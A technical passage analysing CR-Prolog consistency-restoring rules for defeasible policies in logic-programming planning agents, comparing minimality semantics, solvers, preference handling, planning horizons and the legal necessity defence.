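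Phan expected natural programs to satisfy both conditions, since a program would rarely derive one rare exception from another. Policies may satisfy them less often, because it is natural to write an emergency licence that covers several lesser ones. It is safer to express such a licence with a separate constraint for each policy and leave the licences unconnected.

The theorem assumes that supports are minimal by number, and its proof relies on all supports having the same size, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly to the 2003 definition. It is also unclear whether the ban on cycles is needed, because Phan found no program that satisfies only the condition on paths and lacks the antichain property.

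### How solvers find the answer sets

When Balduccini and Gelfond introduced cr-rules, they had implemented only an algorithm they called naive. *Developing an inference engine for CR-Prolog with preferences*, a thesis from Texas Tech University, describes an early attempt at a better one. CRMODELS became the standard solver, and Phan judged it efficient enough for medium-sized programs.

Balai and colleagues describe how CRModels2, the solver's second version, searches. It uses an ordinary ASP solver to try candidate supports in order of size, starting with the regular rules alone, then supports with one cr-rule, then two, and so on. The first support it finds is minimal in both senses, because it would have found any smaller one earlier. To obtain every answer set of the 2003 definition, a solver would have to continue to larger sizes and skip any candidate that contains a support it has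 already found.

Trying the sets one at a time would be impractical for a large program. The Shuttle problems that Balai and colleagues used have more than 1,200 cr-rules and supports of up to eight rules. There are about 287 million ways to choose three rules out of 1,200, and about 10^20 ways to choose eight. A practical solver has to call the underlying ASP solver to find any answer set with exactly k appl atoms, and rely on that solver's search methods to exclude most of the combinations.

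SPARC takes a different route. It is a version of CR-Prolog in which the programmer declares each predicate and the type of each of its arguments. This helps to catch slips such as the misprinted "occur" in the published Shuttle rules. Balai and colleagues translated SPARC programs into the language of DLV, an ASP solver that supports weak constraints. The cr-rule for p1 becomes three rules:

```
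appl(rn(1)) or ¬appl(rn(1)).
:~ appl(rn(1)).
can_violate(p1) ← appl(rn(1)).
```

The first rule lets the solver choose whether to apply the cr-rule. The second is a weak constraint, which the solver violates each time it applies the cr-rule. The third derives the licence. DLV looks for answer sets that violate as few weak constraints as possible, so it applies as few cr-rules as possible. Balai and colleagues proved that the translated program has the same answer sets as the original, apart from the appl literals. The proof depends on their definition of minimality, which counts the cr-rules applied. If minimality were defined by set inclusion, the translation would be wrong, because it would lose plan b in the example with three policies.

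They had hoped that the translation would be much faster than CRModels2, which cannot exploit the inner workings of the solver beneath it. On most problems it turned out to be slower. These are the times in seconds for two sets of problems:

| Problem | CRModels2 | Translation to DLV |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about intentions, task 1 | 104 | 11 |
| Reasoning about intentions, task 2 | 104 | 101 |
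| Shuttle, instance 1 | 29.0 | 74.0 |
| Shuttle, instance 2 | 11.6 | 34.0 |
| Shuttle, instance 3 | 6.0 | 8,907 |
| Shuttle, instance 4 | 30.5 | 22,790 |

In the intention problems, an agent plans to meet somebody in another room and later has to recognize that the meeting has already happened. The translation was clearly faster than CRModels2 on the first of these tasks, but on the last Shuttle problem it took more than six hours, while CRModels2 took half a minute.

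In a third set of problems, the task was to find the shortest path between two points in a random graph. Balai and colleagues varied the number of points and the density of connections, and CRModels2 was faster in 16 of 19 settings. They suggested that CRModels2 does well when supports are small, because it starts with the smallest, and that the translation does better when supports are large.

Their figures only partly fit this. The translation was faster in three settings, two of which had supports of 16 rules, the largest size reported. But CRModels2 took only 5.1 and 5.7 seconds on these two, less than on most settings with smaller supports. The translation's time changed instead, rising from under a second on the sparsest graphs to more than an hour on some denser ones. The two systems also used different ASP solvers, Clasp for CRModels2 and DLV for the translation, so the test can't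 separate the merits of the methods from those of the solvers.

### How hard the problem is

The choice between inclusion and number also affects the theoretical difficulty, for example in programs without variables whose regular rules have no "or" in their heads. The circuit's program can take this form, because Phan's paper shows how to replace "or" with default negation when the graph has no cycles.

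For such a program, deciding whether the agent has any plan, with or without violations, is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here the proposed solution is a set of cr-rules and an answer set, and the computer only needs to verify that the program has that answer set when those cr-rules are applied.

Deciding whether some answer set contains can_violate(p1) is harder under inclusion, because after finding such an answer set, one must also show that no proper subset of its licences would suffice, which requires another search. The problem therefore belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Solutions to problems in Σ₂ᵖ can be checked quickly by a computer that has access to a solver for NP problems.

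*Preferred Answer Sets for Ordered Logic Programs* (Van Nieuwenborgh and Vermeir, 2004) also points to the class Σ₂ᵖ. In an ordered program, the agent may leave a less important rule unsatisfied to satisfy a more important one. The paper shows that such programs can simulate cr-rules, and that their semantics has the same complexity as logic programming with "or" in rule heads, for which deciding whether an answer set exists is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

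When minimality is judged by the number of licences, a computer can find the smallest sufficient number by binary search. With 1,200 cr-rules, this takes at most 11 questions of the form "is there an answer set with at most k licences?" One more question determines whether an answer set of that size contains can_violate(p1), and all 12 questions are in NP. This shortcut isn't available when minimality is judged by set inclusion, because minimal sets can have many different sizes.

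### Running such programs with current solvers

Phan ran a program with a cr-rule on SPARC 2.52 in 2018. But a designer who wants to minimize the number of licences doesn't need a dedicated solver, because the three-rule translation works with any solver that supports weak constraints.

For minimality by inclusion, it is enough to run an ordinary solver several times on the translated program without its weak constraints:

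1. Find any answer set and note the set X of cr-rules that it applies.
2. Add constraints that forbid every cr-rule outside X and also forbid applying all of X together.
3. Run the solver again. If it finds an answer set, repeat the procedure with the new, smaller set. If it finds none, X is minimal.

The set shrinks each time, so a procedure that starts with eight licences needs at most eight further runs. It finds one minimal set, which depends on the starting point. In the example with three policies, it may stop at {p1} or at {p2, p3}.

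A designer who wants to compare all the candidates can also use ordinary answer set programs. *Translating LPOD and CR-Prolog2 into Standard Answer Set Programs* (2018) turns a program in CR-Prolog2, an extension of CR-Prolog, into a family of ordinary programs called assumption programs. The answer sets of this family match the generalized answer sets of the original program, apart from the auxiliary atoms that the translation adds.

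## Ranking policies against each other

Comparing violations by inclusion or by count doesn't account for how serious they are. In CR-Prolog, a designer can rank violations with atoms of the form prefer(r1,r2), where r1 and r2 name cr-rules. This means the agent considers a solution that uses r2 only if it can't find one that uses r1. Each of these cr-rules permits the agent to violate a policy, so the preferred cr-rule is the one for the less important policy.

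### Lunch or dinner

Balduccini gives an example with two policies, against skipping lunch and against skipping dinner. If the agent has to skip one of them, it should skip lunch. With M standing for either meal, a single constraint covers both policies:

```
← skip(M), not allowed(skip(M)).

skipl: allowed(skip(lunch)) +← .
skipd: allowed(skip(dinner)) +← .

prefer(skipl, skipd).
```

To give the last line a meaning, Balduccini and Gelfond add four rules to the translated program, in which appl(r) stands for the assumption that cr-rule r applies:

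```
is_preferred(R1,R2) ← prefer(R1,R2).
is_preferred(R1,R2) ← prefer(R1,R3), is_preferred(R3,R2).
← is_preferred(R,R).
← appl(R1), appl(R2), is_preferred(R1,R2).
```

The first two rules define the transitive closure of the ranking, so if a ranks above b and b ranks above c, then a ranks above c. The third bans cycles, and the fourth forbids the agent from applying two cr-rules together when one ranks above the other.

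The generalized answer sets that are minimal by inclusion are now only candidates for answer sets. Candidate A is better than candidate B if A contains appl(r1), B contains appl(r2), and both contain is_preferred(r1,r2). The program's answer sets are the candidates that no candidate is better than, with their auxiliary atoms removed.

| The agent's day | Licences that would suffice | Result |
|---|---|---|
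| Time for both meals | None | It eats both |
| Time for either meal, but not both | {skipl} or {skipd} | It skips lunch |
| Time for lunch only | {skipd} | It skips dinner |
| No time for either meal | {skipl, skipd} | It has no plan |

In the second row, the candidate with skipl is better than the one with skipd, so only the first remains. In the third row, no candidate has skipl alone, so the preference has no effect. In the last row, the fourth rule removes the only solution.

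If a designer creates a cycle by ranking a above b and b above a, the third rule makes the whole program inconsistent, so the agent has no plan even for goals it could reach without any violation. The definition in Balduccini's dissertation only stops the agent from using licences that belong to a cycle and leaves compliant plans unaffected.

### Preferences that depend on circumstances

A preference can have a body, like any other rule. In the Shuttle planner, r1 is the licence for the crossfeed and r2 the licence for computer commands. Balduccini ranks them according to the state of the on-board computer:

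```
prefer(r2(R2,T2), r1(R1,T1)) ← computer_reliable.
prefer(r1(R1,T1), r2(R2,T2)) ← ¬computer_reliable.
```

If the computer is reliable, the planner uses the crossfeed only when computer commands won't work. If it is unreliable, the planner uses computer commands only when the crossfeed won't work. Because the second rule uses classical negation, neither licence ranks above the other when the planner has no information about the computer.

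Such conditions can produce a cycle by accident. Suppose a designer adds a rule that ranks the crossfeed first whenever time is short. When time is short and the computer is reliable, both orders hold and the program has no answer set.

A preference counts only if it holds in both of the candidates being compared, which matters when the agent can influence the condition the preference depends on. In another of Balduccini's examples, after a big breakfast it is better to skip lunch than dinner, and otherwise it is better to skip dinner. Suppose the agent hasn't had breakfast yet and must skip one of the later meals. Of the plans with a big breakfast, the one that skips lunch is better, and of the plans without one, the one that skips dinner is better. No preference holds in both of these better plans, so neither is better than the other, and the agent can choose either.

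### A conflict on the Space Shuttle

Balduccini describes a situation in which two reasonable preferences leave the Shuttle planner with no plan. Besides the crossfeed, the Reaction Control System can draw propellant from the Orbital Maneuvering System (OMS). The Shuttle needs the OMS jets for a safe re-entry, and propellant can't flow back to them, so the planner should use this source only if no plan with the crossfeed exists. The crew can also repair damaged switches, but this may take very long and cause short circuits, so computer commands come first. To keep the example short, Balduccini uses one licence for each kind of violation:

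```
xfeed: xfeed_allowed +← .
oms: omsfeed_allowed +← .
prefer(xfeed, oms).

ccs: ccs_allowed +← .
rep: repair_allowed +← .
prefer(ccs, rep).
```

Now suppose that a manoeuvre needs the left jets, but leaking valves cut them off from their own tanks. Damaged wires prevent the computer from moving the crossfeed valves, and the switches for the OMS feed are stuck. Two plans remain:

| | Source of propellant | Means of moving the valves |
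|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | OMS feed | Computer commands |
| Plan 2 | Crossfeed | Switches, after a repair |

Plan 1 needs the licences {oms, ccs} and plan 2 needs {xfeed, rep}. Neither set contains the other, so both plans are candidates. Plan 2 is better than plan 1 because xfeed ranks above oms, but plan 1 is also better than plan 2 because ccs ranks above rep. Each plan eliminates the other, so the program has no answer set.

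Balduccini defends this result. He calls these preferences binding, meaning that they prescribe how to reason. A flight controller would go back and forth between the two plans in the same way, and would then consult colleagues about the rest of the mission, which the planner has no information about. In his dissertation, Balduccini adds that if the program returned both plans, users couldn't tell them from plans that satisfy every preference and would have to study every result carefully, which would defeat much of the purpose of automating the task.

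This defence is reasonable for a program that advises experts, but weaker for an agent that has to act without consulting anyone. An empty result is also ambiguous, because the planner returns the same thing when the faults make the goal physically impossible. Balduccini mentions that a few more cr-rules would let the planner report the conflict, but he doesn't give them. A simple check is to delete the preferences and rerun the program. If it now has an answer set, the preferences were the obstacle.

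### What Pareto optimality would return

Under Pareto optimality, one option is better than another only if it is better in some respect and worse in none. Balduccini and Mellarkod restate this for cr-rules in *CR-Prolog with Ordered Disjunction*. Option A dominates option B if some preference favours A over B and none favours B over A. In the Shuttle conflict, one preference favours the first plan and another favours the second, so neither dominates and both remain.

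Balduccini and Gelfond reported, from experiments and without a proof, that their definition and a version of Pareto optimality seem to differ only when preferences conflict. The restated criterion makes this clear, because under it the two comparisons differ only on pairs in which each candidate is better than the other.

The restated criterion can still leave the agent with no plan. Suppose x1 ranks above x2, y1 above y2, and z1 above z2, and the only three plans need the licences {x1, z2}, {y1, x2} and {z1, y2}. The first plan dominates the second, the second dominates the third, and the third dominates the first. All three are ruled out because each is dominated by another, even though no two dominate each other.

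### When the agent must break two ranked policies

The agent with no time for either meal had no plan, even though both of its policies were defeasible. Without the preference, it would have skipped both meals. The designer meant only to say which violation is worse, but the ranking also prevented the agent from violating both policies.

This could easily happen on the Shuttle. Suppose the left tanks are unusable and the crossfeed switches are stuck, so the only remedy is a computer command that opens a crossfeed valve. That one command needs both a crossfeed licence and a computer licence. If the controllers have ranked the two, the planner returns no plan. The ranking also applies across all subsystems and time steps, so it rules out a plan that opens the crossfeed with a switch at step 1 and sends an unrelated computer command at step 4. The 2004 test couldn't reveal this because it left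 out the preferences.

Since the ranking is transitive, the problem grows with the number of policies. If a designer puts ten policies in a complete order, no plan may break more than one of them, although it may break that one repeatedly.

CR-Prolog2 also forbids applying two rules together when one is preferred to the other, and Balduccini's dissertation makes this a condition on every solution. He notes that the condition follows from the meaning of prefer(r1,r2), which lets the agent use r2 only if r1 yields no solution.

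Restoring these plans would require both deleting the rule and making the comparison ignore the licences that both candidates use. Without the second change, a candidate that applies both skipl and skipd satisfies the definition of being better than itself, and two such candidates are each better than the other.

A designer can avoid the problem within the language by adding a separate licence for the double violation and ranking it last:

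```
← skip(M), not allowed(skip(M)), not allowed(skip(both)).

skipb: allowed(skip(both)) +← .
prefer(skipd, skipb).
```

This constraint replaces the earlier one. On a day with no time for either meal, skipb alone restores consistency, and on any other day a better licence is available. However, this approach scales poorly, because ten fully ranked policies have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each would need its own licence.

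### CR-Prolog2

CR-Prolog, as defined in 2003, first discards the solutions that aren't minimal and then applies the preferences. CR-Prolog2 reverses this order, applying the preferences to all generalized answer sets and then keeping the minimal ones among those that remain. Balduccini and Mellarkod argue that preferences should come first because the programmer has stated them explicitly.

In one example, a person can exercise the whole body either by swimming and playing ball or by lifting weights and running. The person prefers running to swimming, and playing ball to lifting weights, but will ignore these preferences if there is no other way. A further cr-rule switches the preferences off in that case.

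As in the Shuttle example, each combination is preferred to the other. The 2003 definition first discards the solutions that ignore the preferences, because they use an extra cr-rule and so aren't minimal. The two remaining solutions then rule each other out, which leaves no exercise plan. CR-Prolog2 removes the two conflicting solutions first. The solutions that ignore the preferences are then the smallest ones left, and both are answer sets.

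The new order has a drawback that the exercise example doesn't bring out: the agent can also ignore a preference when there is no conflict. Suppose the agent may give up its preference for skipping lunch:

```
prefer(skipl,skipd) ← not ¬prefer(skipl,skipd).
giveup: ¬prefer(skipl,skipd) +← .
```

On a day with time for only one meal, the two definitions give these results:

| Cr-rules applied | 2003 definition | CR-Prolog2 |
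|---|---|---|
| skipl | Answer set | Answer set |
| skipd | Worse than skipl | Worse than skipl |
| giveup, skipl | Not minimal | Not minimal |
| giveup, skipd | Not minimal | Answer set |

In the last row, only the solution with skipd alone could show that giveup is unnecessary. CR-Prolog2 has already removed that solution, so the agent may skip dinner for no reason.

The same thing happens in one of Balduccini and Mellarkod's own examples. A person prefers ice cream to cake and coffee to tea, but can't have ice cream with coffee. Balduccini and Mellarkod encode both preferences so that the person can give them up, and they list two answer sets, ice cream with tea and cake with coffee. Their definitions also allow a third, cake with tea, in which the person gives up both preferences.

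An unused licence can also affect the result. Suppose the agent can reach its goal either by skipping dinner or by arriving late, and lateness is unranked. Arriving late with an unused licence to skip lunch ranks above skipping dinner. CR-Prolog2 therefore returns only the late arrival, while the 2003 definition returns both options.

CR-Prolog2 also adds ordered disjunction, which Gerhard Brewka had introduced in 2002 in logic programs with ordered disjunction (LPOD). A head of the form A × B means that the agent must believe A if possible, and otherwise B. When the ranking of some options is complete, one cr-rule can then replace several. The licences for lunch and dinner become

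```
r: allowed(skip(lunch)) × allowed(skip(dinner)) +← .
```

Balduccini and Mellarkod's larger example is a car that won't start. Electrical faults are more likely than mechanical ones, a flat battery is more likely than a burnt fuse, and a stuck clutch sensor is more likely than a loose belt. Encoding these rankings takes two cr-rules and one preference with ordered disjunction, compared with six cr-rules and three preferences without it.

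### Preferences in other extensions

LPOD has no cr-rules. It gives each answer set a degree for every ordered rule: 1 if the first option holds, 2 if the second does, and so on. The result depends heavily on how one compares these degrees. *Translating LPOD and CR-Prolog2 into Standard Answer Set Programs* illustrates this with three hotels near the Grand Canyon, which the program ranks by distance and by stars:

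| Hotel | Degree for distance | Degree for stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1: close, two stars | 1 | 3 |
| 2: medium distance, three stars | 2 | 2 |
| 3: too far, four stars | 4 | 1 |

Pareto optimality keeps all three hotels. Adding up the degrees keeps hotels 1 and 2, which both total 4. Comparing the sets of rules satisfied to degree 1 by inclusion keeps hotels 1 and 3. Counting the rules satisfied to each degree, starting with degree 1, keeps only hotel 1.

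LPOD also assigns degree 1 to a rule whose body doesn't hold. Balduccini and Mellarkod illustrate the effect with a game show. John would rather play than give up, and if he plays, he would rather win $200,000 than $100,000. He can't win the larger prize. Playing for $100,000 has degree 1 for the first preference and degree 2 for the second. Giving up has degree 2 for the first and degree 1 for the second, because the rule about prizes no longer applies. Under Pareto optimality, LPOD therefore accepts both options, while CR-Prolog2 returns only the one in which John plays. An agent with policies could exploit this by abandoning a task to avoid the less preferred outcomes that come with it.

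The ordered programs of Van Nieuwenborgh and Vermeir rank the rules themselves. Answer set A is at least as good as answer set B if, for every rule that only B satisfies, there is a more important rule that only A satisfies. On the exercise problem, their semantics returns both combinations. They prove that the "at least as good" relation is a partial order, so two different sets of satisfied rules can't each be better than the other, and if a finite program has any answer sets, the ranking always leaves at least one. CR-Prolog's "better than" relation isn't a partial order, so a ranking can eliminate every plan.

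Another approach ranks literals. *Expressing Preferences Declaratively in Logic-based Agent Languages* (Costantini, Tocchio and Dell'Acqua, 2007) describes a method by Sakama and Inoue that allows conditional preferences, such as preferring coffee to tea only when sleepy. The method compares two answer sets only by the elements they don't share, so plans that commit the same two violations don't eliminate each other.

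Costantini and colleagues attach each preference to the rule for a particular event. An agent can then prefer accepting a dinner invitation to refusing it, but prefer refusing a dull work meeting to accepting it. The agent applies these preferences only to actions that are feasible at the time, so it still attends the meeting if it has no excuse. In CR-Prolog, a preference holds throughout the program, and to limit it to one event the designer has to add that event as a condition in the preference's body.

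## What "no compliant plan" leaves out

A ranking takes effect only after the solver finds that no compliant plan exists. Balduccini and Gelfond take this to show that a violation is "strictly necessary". But the solver considers only plans up to a certain length, for one fixed goal, in the agent's own model of the world. Balduccini and Gelfond don't examine the consequences of these limits, which can be worked out from the rules of their circuit.

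### Compliant plans beyond the horizon

Suppose sw2 starts closed and sw1 starts open, both switches are locked, and the agent may perform only one action per step. It wants b1 lit, and policy p1 again says that both switches should not be closed at the same time. The agent has two sensible plans:

- unlock(sw1), flip(sw1). This lights b1 after two steps, but sw2 is still closed, so the plan violates p1.
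- unlock(sw2), flip(sw2), unlock(sw1), flip(sw1). This opens sw2 first, so it lights b1 after four steps and complies with p1.

Every compliant plan takes at least four steps, because the agent has to unlock and flip each switch. With a horizon of two or three, the regular rules have no answer set, so the solver applies r(p1) and the agent breaks the policy. With a horizon of four, the regular rules have an answer set, and the solver no longer returns any plan that breaks the policy. In ordinary planning, a longer horizon can only add plans, but here it also removes some.

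In the circuit example, the shortest plan needs one licence and the four-step plan needs none, so a planner that stops at the shortest plan will break the policy unnecessarily. The Shuttle planner USA-Smart searches this way, with its cr-rules available from the start. If a four-step plan uses the crossfeed and a five-step plan doesn't, USA-Smart returns the four-step plan. Balduccini describes the result as "both the shortest and the one that uses the minimum number of cr-rules", but the number of cr-rules is minimal only among plans of the shortest length.

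To fix this, the designer can search every length for a compliant plan before allowing any violation. For the circuit, leaving out the cr-rule r(p1) makes the policy strict, so the designer first searches without it and adds it only if that search fails at every length. USA-Smart needs a slightly different search, because every plan that contains an action violates its policy against needless actions. The first search should leave out only the cr-rules for the crossfeed and for computer commands. If it fails, the designer could restore one of these at a time before restoring both, since a search with both might again choose a short plan with two kinds of violation over a longer plan with one.

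The revised method takes more computation, mostly on problems where a violation is necessary, which are also the ones where flight controllers would need an answer most urgently. Suppose the shortest plan has four steps and every plan needs the crossfeed. USA-Smart's method, starting from length 0, finds a plan on its fifth run. The revised method must establish that no compliant plan of up to ten steps exists before it starts the search that allows violations. The program also grows with the horizon. The Shuttle has more than 200 actions, so there are over 800 possible action-step pairs in four steps and over 2,000 in ten.

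The revised method also returns longer plans, so the agent would take ten steps to avoid a minor violation even when two steps would reach the goal. As a compromise, a designer could accept a compliant plan only if it is at most, say, three steps longer than the shortest plan, compliant or not. This limits how much delay the agent accepts to follow a policy. Searching for the shortest plan first sets that limit at zero, perhaps without the designer noticing.

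Even the revised method shows only that no compliant plan exists within its maximum length. For a small domain, one can set that maximum high enough to determine whether any compliant plan exists. The circuit has 128 states, and if a compliant plan passes through the same state twice, the agent can skip the steps in between and still comply. So if any compliant plan exists, one exists with at most 127 steps. For the version with ten switches and ten bulbs, the same argument gives a limit of more than two billion steps, which is useless in practice.

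### Any goal can justify a violation

In the planning program, a defeasible policy is a constraint with an inhibitor, and the goal is a constraint without one. Whenever the two conflict, the agent breaks the policy, however trivial the goal is. It will break p1 to light both bulbs as a decoration as readily as it would to light them for a surgeon.

A designer can change this by making the goal defeasible too:

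```
← not goal_achieved, not give_up.

r(g): give_up +← .

prefer(r(g), r(p1)).
```

The first rule replaces the old constraint on the goal. The preference means that the agent considers violating p1 only if giving up the goal doesn't restore consistency. Since doing nothing rarely violates a policy, giving up almost always restores it. The table compares the original program with the two possible rankings:

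| | Goal as a plain constraint | prefer(r(g), r(p1)) | prefer(r(p1), r(g)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compliant plan exists | The agent follows it | The agent follows it | The agent follows it |
| Every plan that reaches the goal breaks p1 | It breaks p1 | It gives up the goal | It breaks p1 |
| No plan reaches the goal | The program has no answer set | It gives up the goal | It gives up the goal |

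When r(g) ranks first, p1 works almost like a strict policy, except that the program still has an answer set when the agent gives up. This answer set contains give_up, so the operator can see what happened. If the program had no answer set, the operator would not be given a reason.

If the designer leaves out the preference, the agent may either break p1 or give up the goal. With several policies, the result then depends on how the solver compares licences. Suppose the goal requires breaking two policies. Both options remain if the solver compares licences by inclusion, but if it counts them, the agent gives up the goal, because giving up takes one licence instead of two. If each step has its own licence, counting would make the agent abandon even an important goal rather than break a minor policy for two steps.

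The ranking can also depend on the goal:

```
prefer(r(g), r(p1)) ← minor_goal.
prefer(r(p1), r(g)) ← not minor_goal.
```

The agent now gives up a minor goal to keep the policy and breaks the policy for any other goal. Somebody still has to decide which goals are minor, because the description of the circuit doesn't include the reason for lighting the bulbs.

Letting the agent give up its goal doesn't work with a search that tries short plans first. At length 0 the agent can't act, so unless it has already reached its goal, the regular rules have no answer set and r(g) restores consistency. The search then stops, so the agent gives up every goal that requires action. To avoid this, the designer has to run the program at the full horizon or add r(g) only after the search for compliant plans has failed at every length.

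The control loop also has to treat give_up as a signal to choose another goal. Once the solver applies r(g), any plan that complies with the policies is acceptable, including one that flips switches for no reason.

A goal with several parts also raises the question of how much of it the agent should give up. Balduccini builds the Shuttle planner's goal from three subgoals, one for each of the forward, left and right subsystems. A separate licence for each subgoal would let the planner prepare the forward jets and drop the left ones. If the manoeuvre needs both, preparing only the forward jets achieves nothing, and it may have been better to leave the propellant system untouched. Subgoals that depend on each other should therefore share a licence.

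### Violations that have already happened

Sometimes a violation is already under way when the agent starts to plan. If both switches are closed at step 0, the solver has to apply r(p1) whatever the goal is, and the single licence then covers the whole plan. The agent may even open one switch and later close it again for no reason.

Making the goal defeasible doesn't help. Both switches are still closed at step 0 if the agent gives up the goal, so r(g) alone doesn't restore consistency. The agent may therefore use r(p1), even though r(g) ranks above it.

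A violation that ended long ago can also disable the policy. The planning program in Balduccini's dissertation contains the agent's recorded history as well as the steps ahead. Suppose the record shows that the agent or somebody else closed both switches at step 4 and opened them soon afterwards. It is now step 10, both switches are open, and the agent wants b1 lit. The plan unlock(sw1), flip(sw1) would comply from now on, but the constraint also applies to step 4, so the solver has to apply r(p1). Plans that close both switches are then as good as plans that don't, for as long as the violation stays in the record.

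The designer can repair this by giving each step its own licence and applying the policy only to steps after the current one, cS:

```
← holds(closed(sw1),S), holds(closed(sw2),S), S > cS, not can_violate(p1,S).

r(p1,S): can_violate(p1,S) +← S > cS.
```

Limiting the policy to future steps would deal with the old violation at step 4, but it isn't enough if both switches are closed and locked now. The agent needs one step to unlock a switch before it can open it, so both will still be closed at the next step. A single licence for that step would again cover the rest of the plan.

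Separate licences without the limit to future steps would also work, as long as the program has no preferences. Every candidate would contain the same licence for step 4, so that licence wouldn't affect the comparison. But if the designer ranks r(g) above every r(p1,S), the semantics forbids applying r(g) together with any r(p1,S). The solver can't avoid the licence for step 4, so the agent could never give up its goal.

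With both changes in place, the agent has to end an existing violation as soon as it can. If both switches are closed and locked at step 0, a plan that waits one step before unlocking either needs a licence for step 2 as well as step 1, so it is discarded when plans are compared by inclusion. The agent may keep both switches closed for longer only if its goal requires it.

### Errors in the agent's model

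The solver can show only that no compliant plan exists in the agent's model. Balduccini assumes in his dissertation that the agent normally has correct and complete knowledge of the transition diagram. He considers this realistic for many domains, but leaves open whether his methods would work where actions have highly uncertain effects.

Suppose again that sw2 is closed, sw1 is open and the agent wants b1 lit, this time with a horizon of four steps. If the model wrongly describes sw2 as jammed, the agent finds no compliant plan and breaks p1 unnecessarily. If sw2 has jammed but the model describes it as working, the agent tries the compliant plan, observes that sw2 stays closed and makes a new plan.

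The agent discovers its mistake only if it wrongly believes that sw2 works. An agent that wrongly believes sw2 has jammed never tries to flip it, and everything it observes while breaking the policy agrees with its model. Balduccini also describes a learning module that corrects the model in response to unexpected observations, but this error produces none. An agent that wrongly believes it cannot comply may therefore break the same policy repeatedly.

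The agent can also introduce such errors itself when it explains what it observes. In the circuit, it records each action as hpd(A,S), short for "happened", and each observation as obs(F,S,t) or obs(F,S,f), depending on whether the fluent was true or false. Balduccini and Gelfond then use two constraints to discard any answer set in which a prediction contradicts an observation:

```
← holds(F,S), obs(F,S,f).
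← ¬holds(F,S), obs(F,S,t).
```

If the agent unlocks and flips sw1 but observes at step 2 that b1 is dark, the regular rules have no answer set. The solver can then apply the cr-rule for a blown bulb or a similar one for a flat battery:

```
r(run_down(batt),S): occurs(run_down(batt),S) +← .
```

Either the battery ran down or the bulb b1 blew, at step 0 or step 1. Balduccini and Gelfond add a preference that makes a flat battery the more likely cause, and the program returns only the two explanations in which the battery ran down. If the agent learns that the battery isn't flat, the program instead returns the two in which the bulb blew.

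Now suppose a designer adds these cr-rules to the planning program, without the preference between them, and also adds a defeasible policy against replacing the battery. The agent's goal is still to light b1. If it assumes that b1 blew, it can replace the bulb without breaking the policy, so it needs only the cr-rule for that event. If it assumes that the battery ran down, it needs both the cr-rule for that event and a licence to replace the battery.

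Neither set of cr-rules contains the other, so comparing them by inclusion keeps both explanations. But a solver that counts cr-rules keeps only the explanation with the blown bulb. Because a blown bulb makes its goal easier to reach, the agent would then believe that the bulb blew, although its observations fit a flat battery equally well.

The designer can't solve this by ranking events above licences or licences above events. With either ranking, the agent can't apply both, so it couldn't replace a battery that really had run down.

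The AAA agent avoids the problem by explaining its observations first and then planning, without cr-rules for outside events. In one of Balduccini and Gelfond's examples, the agent concludes that b1 blew at step 1 and adds hpd(blow_up(b1),1) to its record. The planning program then treats this as something that happened. Balduccini and Gelfond warn in a footnote that storing a conclusion this way can cause problems if later evidence contradicts it.

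With a defeasible policy, the problem can arise before any later evidence appears. An agent that prefers the flat-battery explanation would record that the battery ran down, find no compliant plan and break the policy by replacing the battery, even if only the bulb had blown. Balduccini and Gelfond have the agent test an explanation by gathering more observations, such as by checking the bulb. A designer could require this test whenever a plan violates a defeasible policy and relies on an untested explanation.

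### The legal defence of necessity

Criminal law has long dealt with a similar question. The defence of necessity covers a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, for example by destroying a dike to save more valuable property from a flood. The related defence of duress covers a person who breaks the law under threat from someone else.

*United States v. Bailey* (1980) concerned four prisoners who escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C., and stayed away for one to three and a half months. They argued that threats and jail conditions had driven them to escape. The U.S. Supreme Court didn't settle the limits of the duress and necessity defences, but it held that under any definition both fail if there was "a reasonable, legal alternative to violating the law". Such an alternative must let the person obey the law and still avoid the threatened harm, just as a compliant plan must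 keep the policy and still reach the goal. The encoding of defeasible policies therefore captures the one condition that the Court found in every version of these defences.

Even this legal test only loosely matches the solver's. The Court asks whether there was a reasonable alternative, while the solver accepts any compliant plan within the horizon, however inconvenient. The horizon excludes very long plans, but designers usually choose it to limit computing time. The legal defence also applies only to people trying to avoid harm. An agent with a defeasible policy against theft could justify stealing a painting on the grounds that it had no lawful way to get it, which a thief can't argue in court.

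#### The balance of harms

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a model statute by the American Law Institute, contains a version of the defence called "choice of evils". According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022), the person must believe that the conduct is necessary to avoid harm, the harm avoided must be greater than the harm that the broken law is meant to prevent, and the legislature must not have plainly intended to exclude the defence. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code, which the University of Nottingham's *Necessity* reproduces in English, is stricter in requiring that the protected interest "substantially" outweigh the one that the person harms.

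The standard encoding has nothing that corresponds to this balance, but a designer can add it as a condition on the licence:

```
r(p1): can_violate(p1) +← harm_averted(N), harm_done(p1,M), N > M.
```

The agent may now break p1 only if reaching the goal prevents more harm than the violation causes. To follow the German rule, the designer could replace the last condition with N > 3*M, although the factor of three would be arbitrary. If a legislature intends to exclude the defence, the corresponding policy has no cr-rule and is strict for every goal.

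An agent should receive these numbers from its designer or operator, and no action in its plan should be able to change them. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, a judge or jury decides which harm is the lesser, and the defendant's own opinion doesn't count.

The condition also checks each policy separately. Suppose a plan prevents a harm of 5 but breaks three policies, and each violation causes a harm of 4. Each violation passes the test, but the total harm is 12. To compare totals, the designer needs a method that adds up harms, such as a penalty for each violation.

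American legislatures have mostly been unwilling to adopt a general balancing rule. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the necessity defence, and that the states that have one restrict it heavily. The Model Penal Code is therefore useful as a list of conditions, but it doesn't describe most American law.

#### Imminence and self-made emergencies

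Some laws require the harm to be close at hand. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute resembles the Model Penal Code but covers only an "imminent harm or evil". The German rule also requires an imminent danger. Universität Trier's *Übersicht*, an outline of section 34, defines this as a danger that could turn into harm at any time, judged by what one could foresee beforehand. A lasting danger can also qualify if it is urgent enough, even if nobody knows when the harm will occur.

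If the agent knows when the harm would occur, a designer can encode imminence with a licence for each step:

```
r(p1,S): can_violate(p1,S) +← threat_at(T), S ≤ T, T ≤ S+2.
```

The agent may now break p1 at a step only if the harm would occur at that step or within the next two steps. This restriction has no benefit within a single plan, because the planning program doesn't allow for unexpected events. It helps over several rounds of the control loop, since an agent that has to wait may observe something that makes a compliant plan possible.

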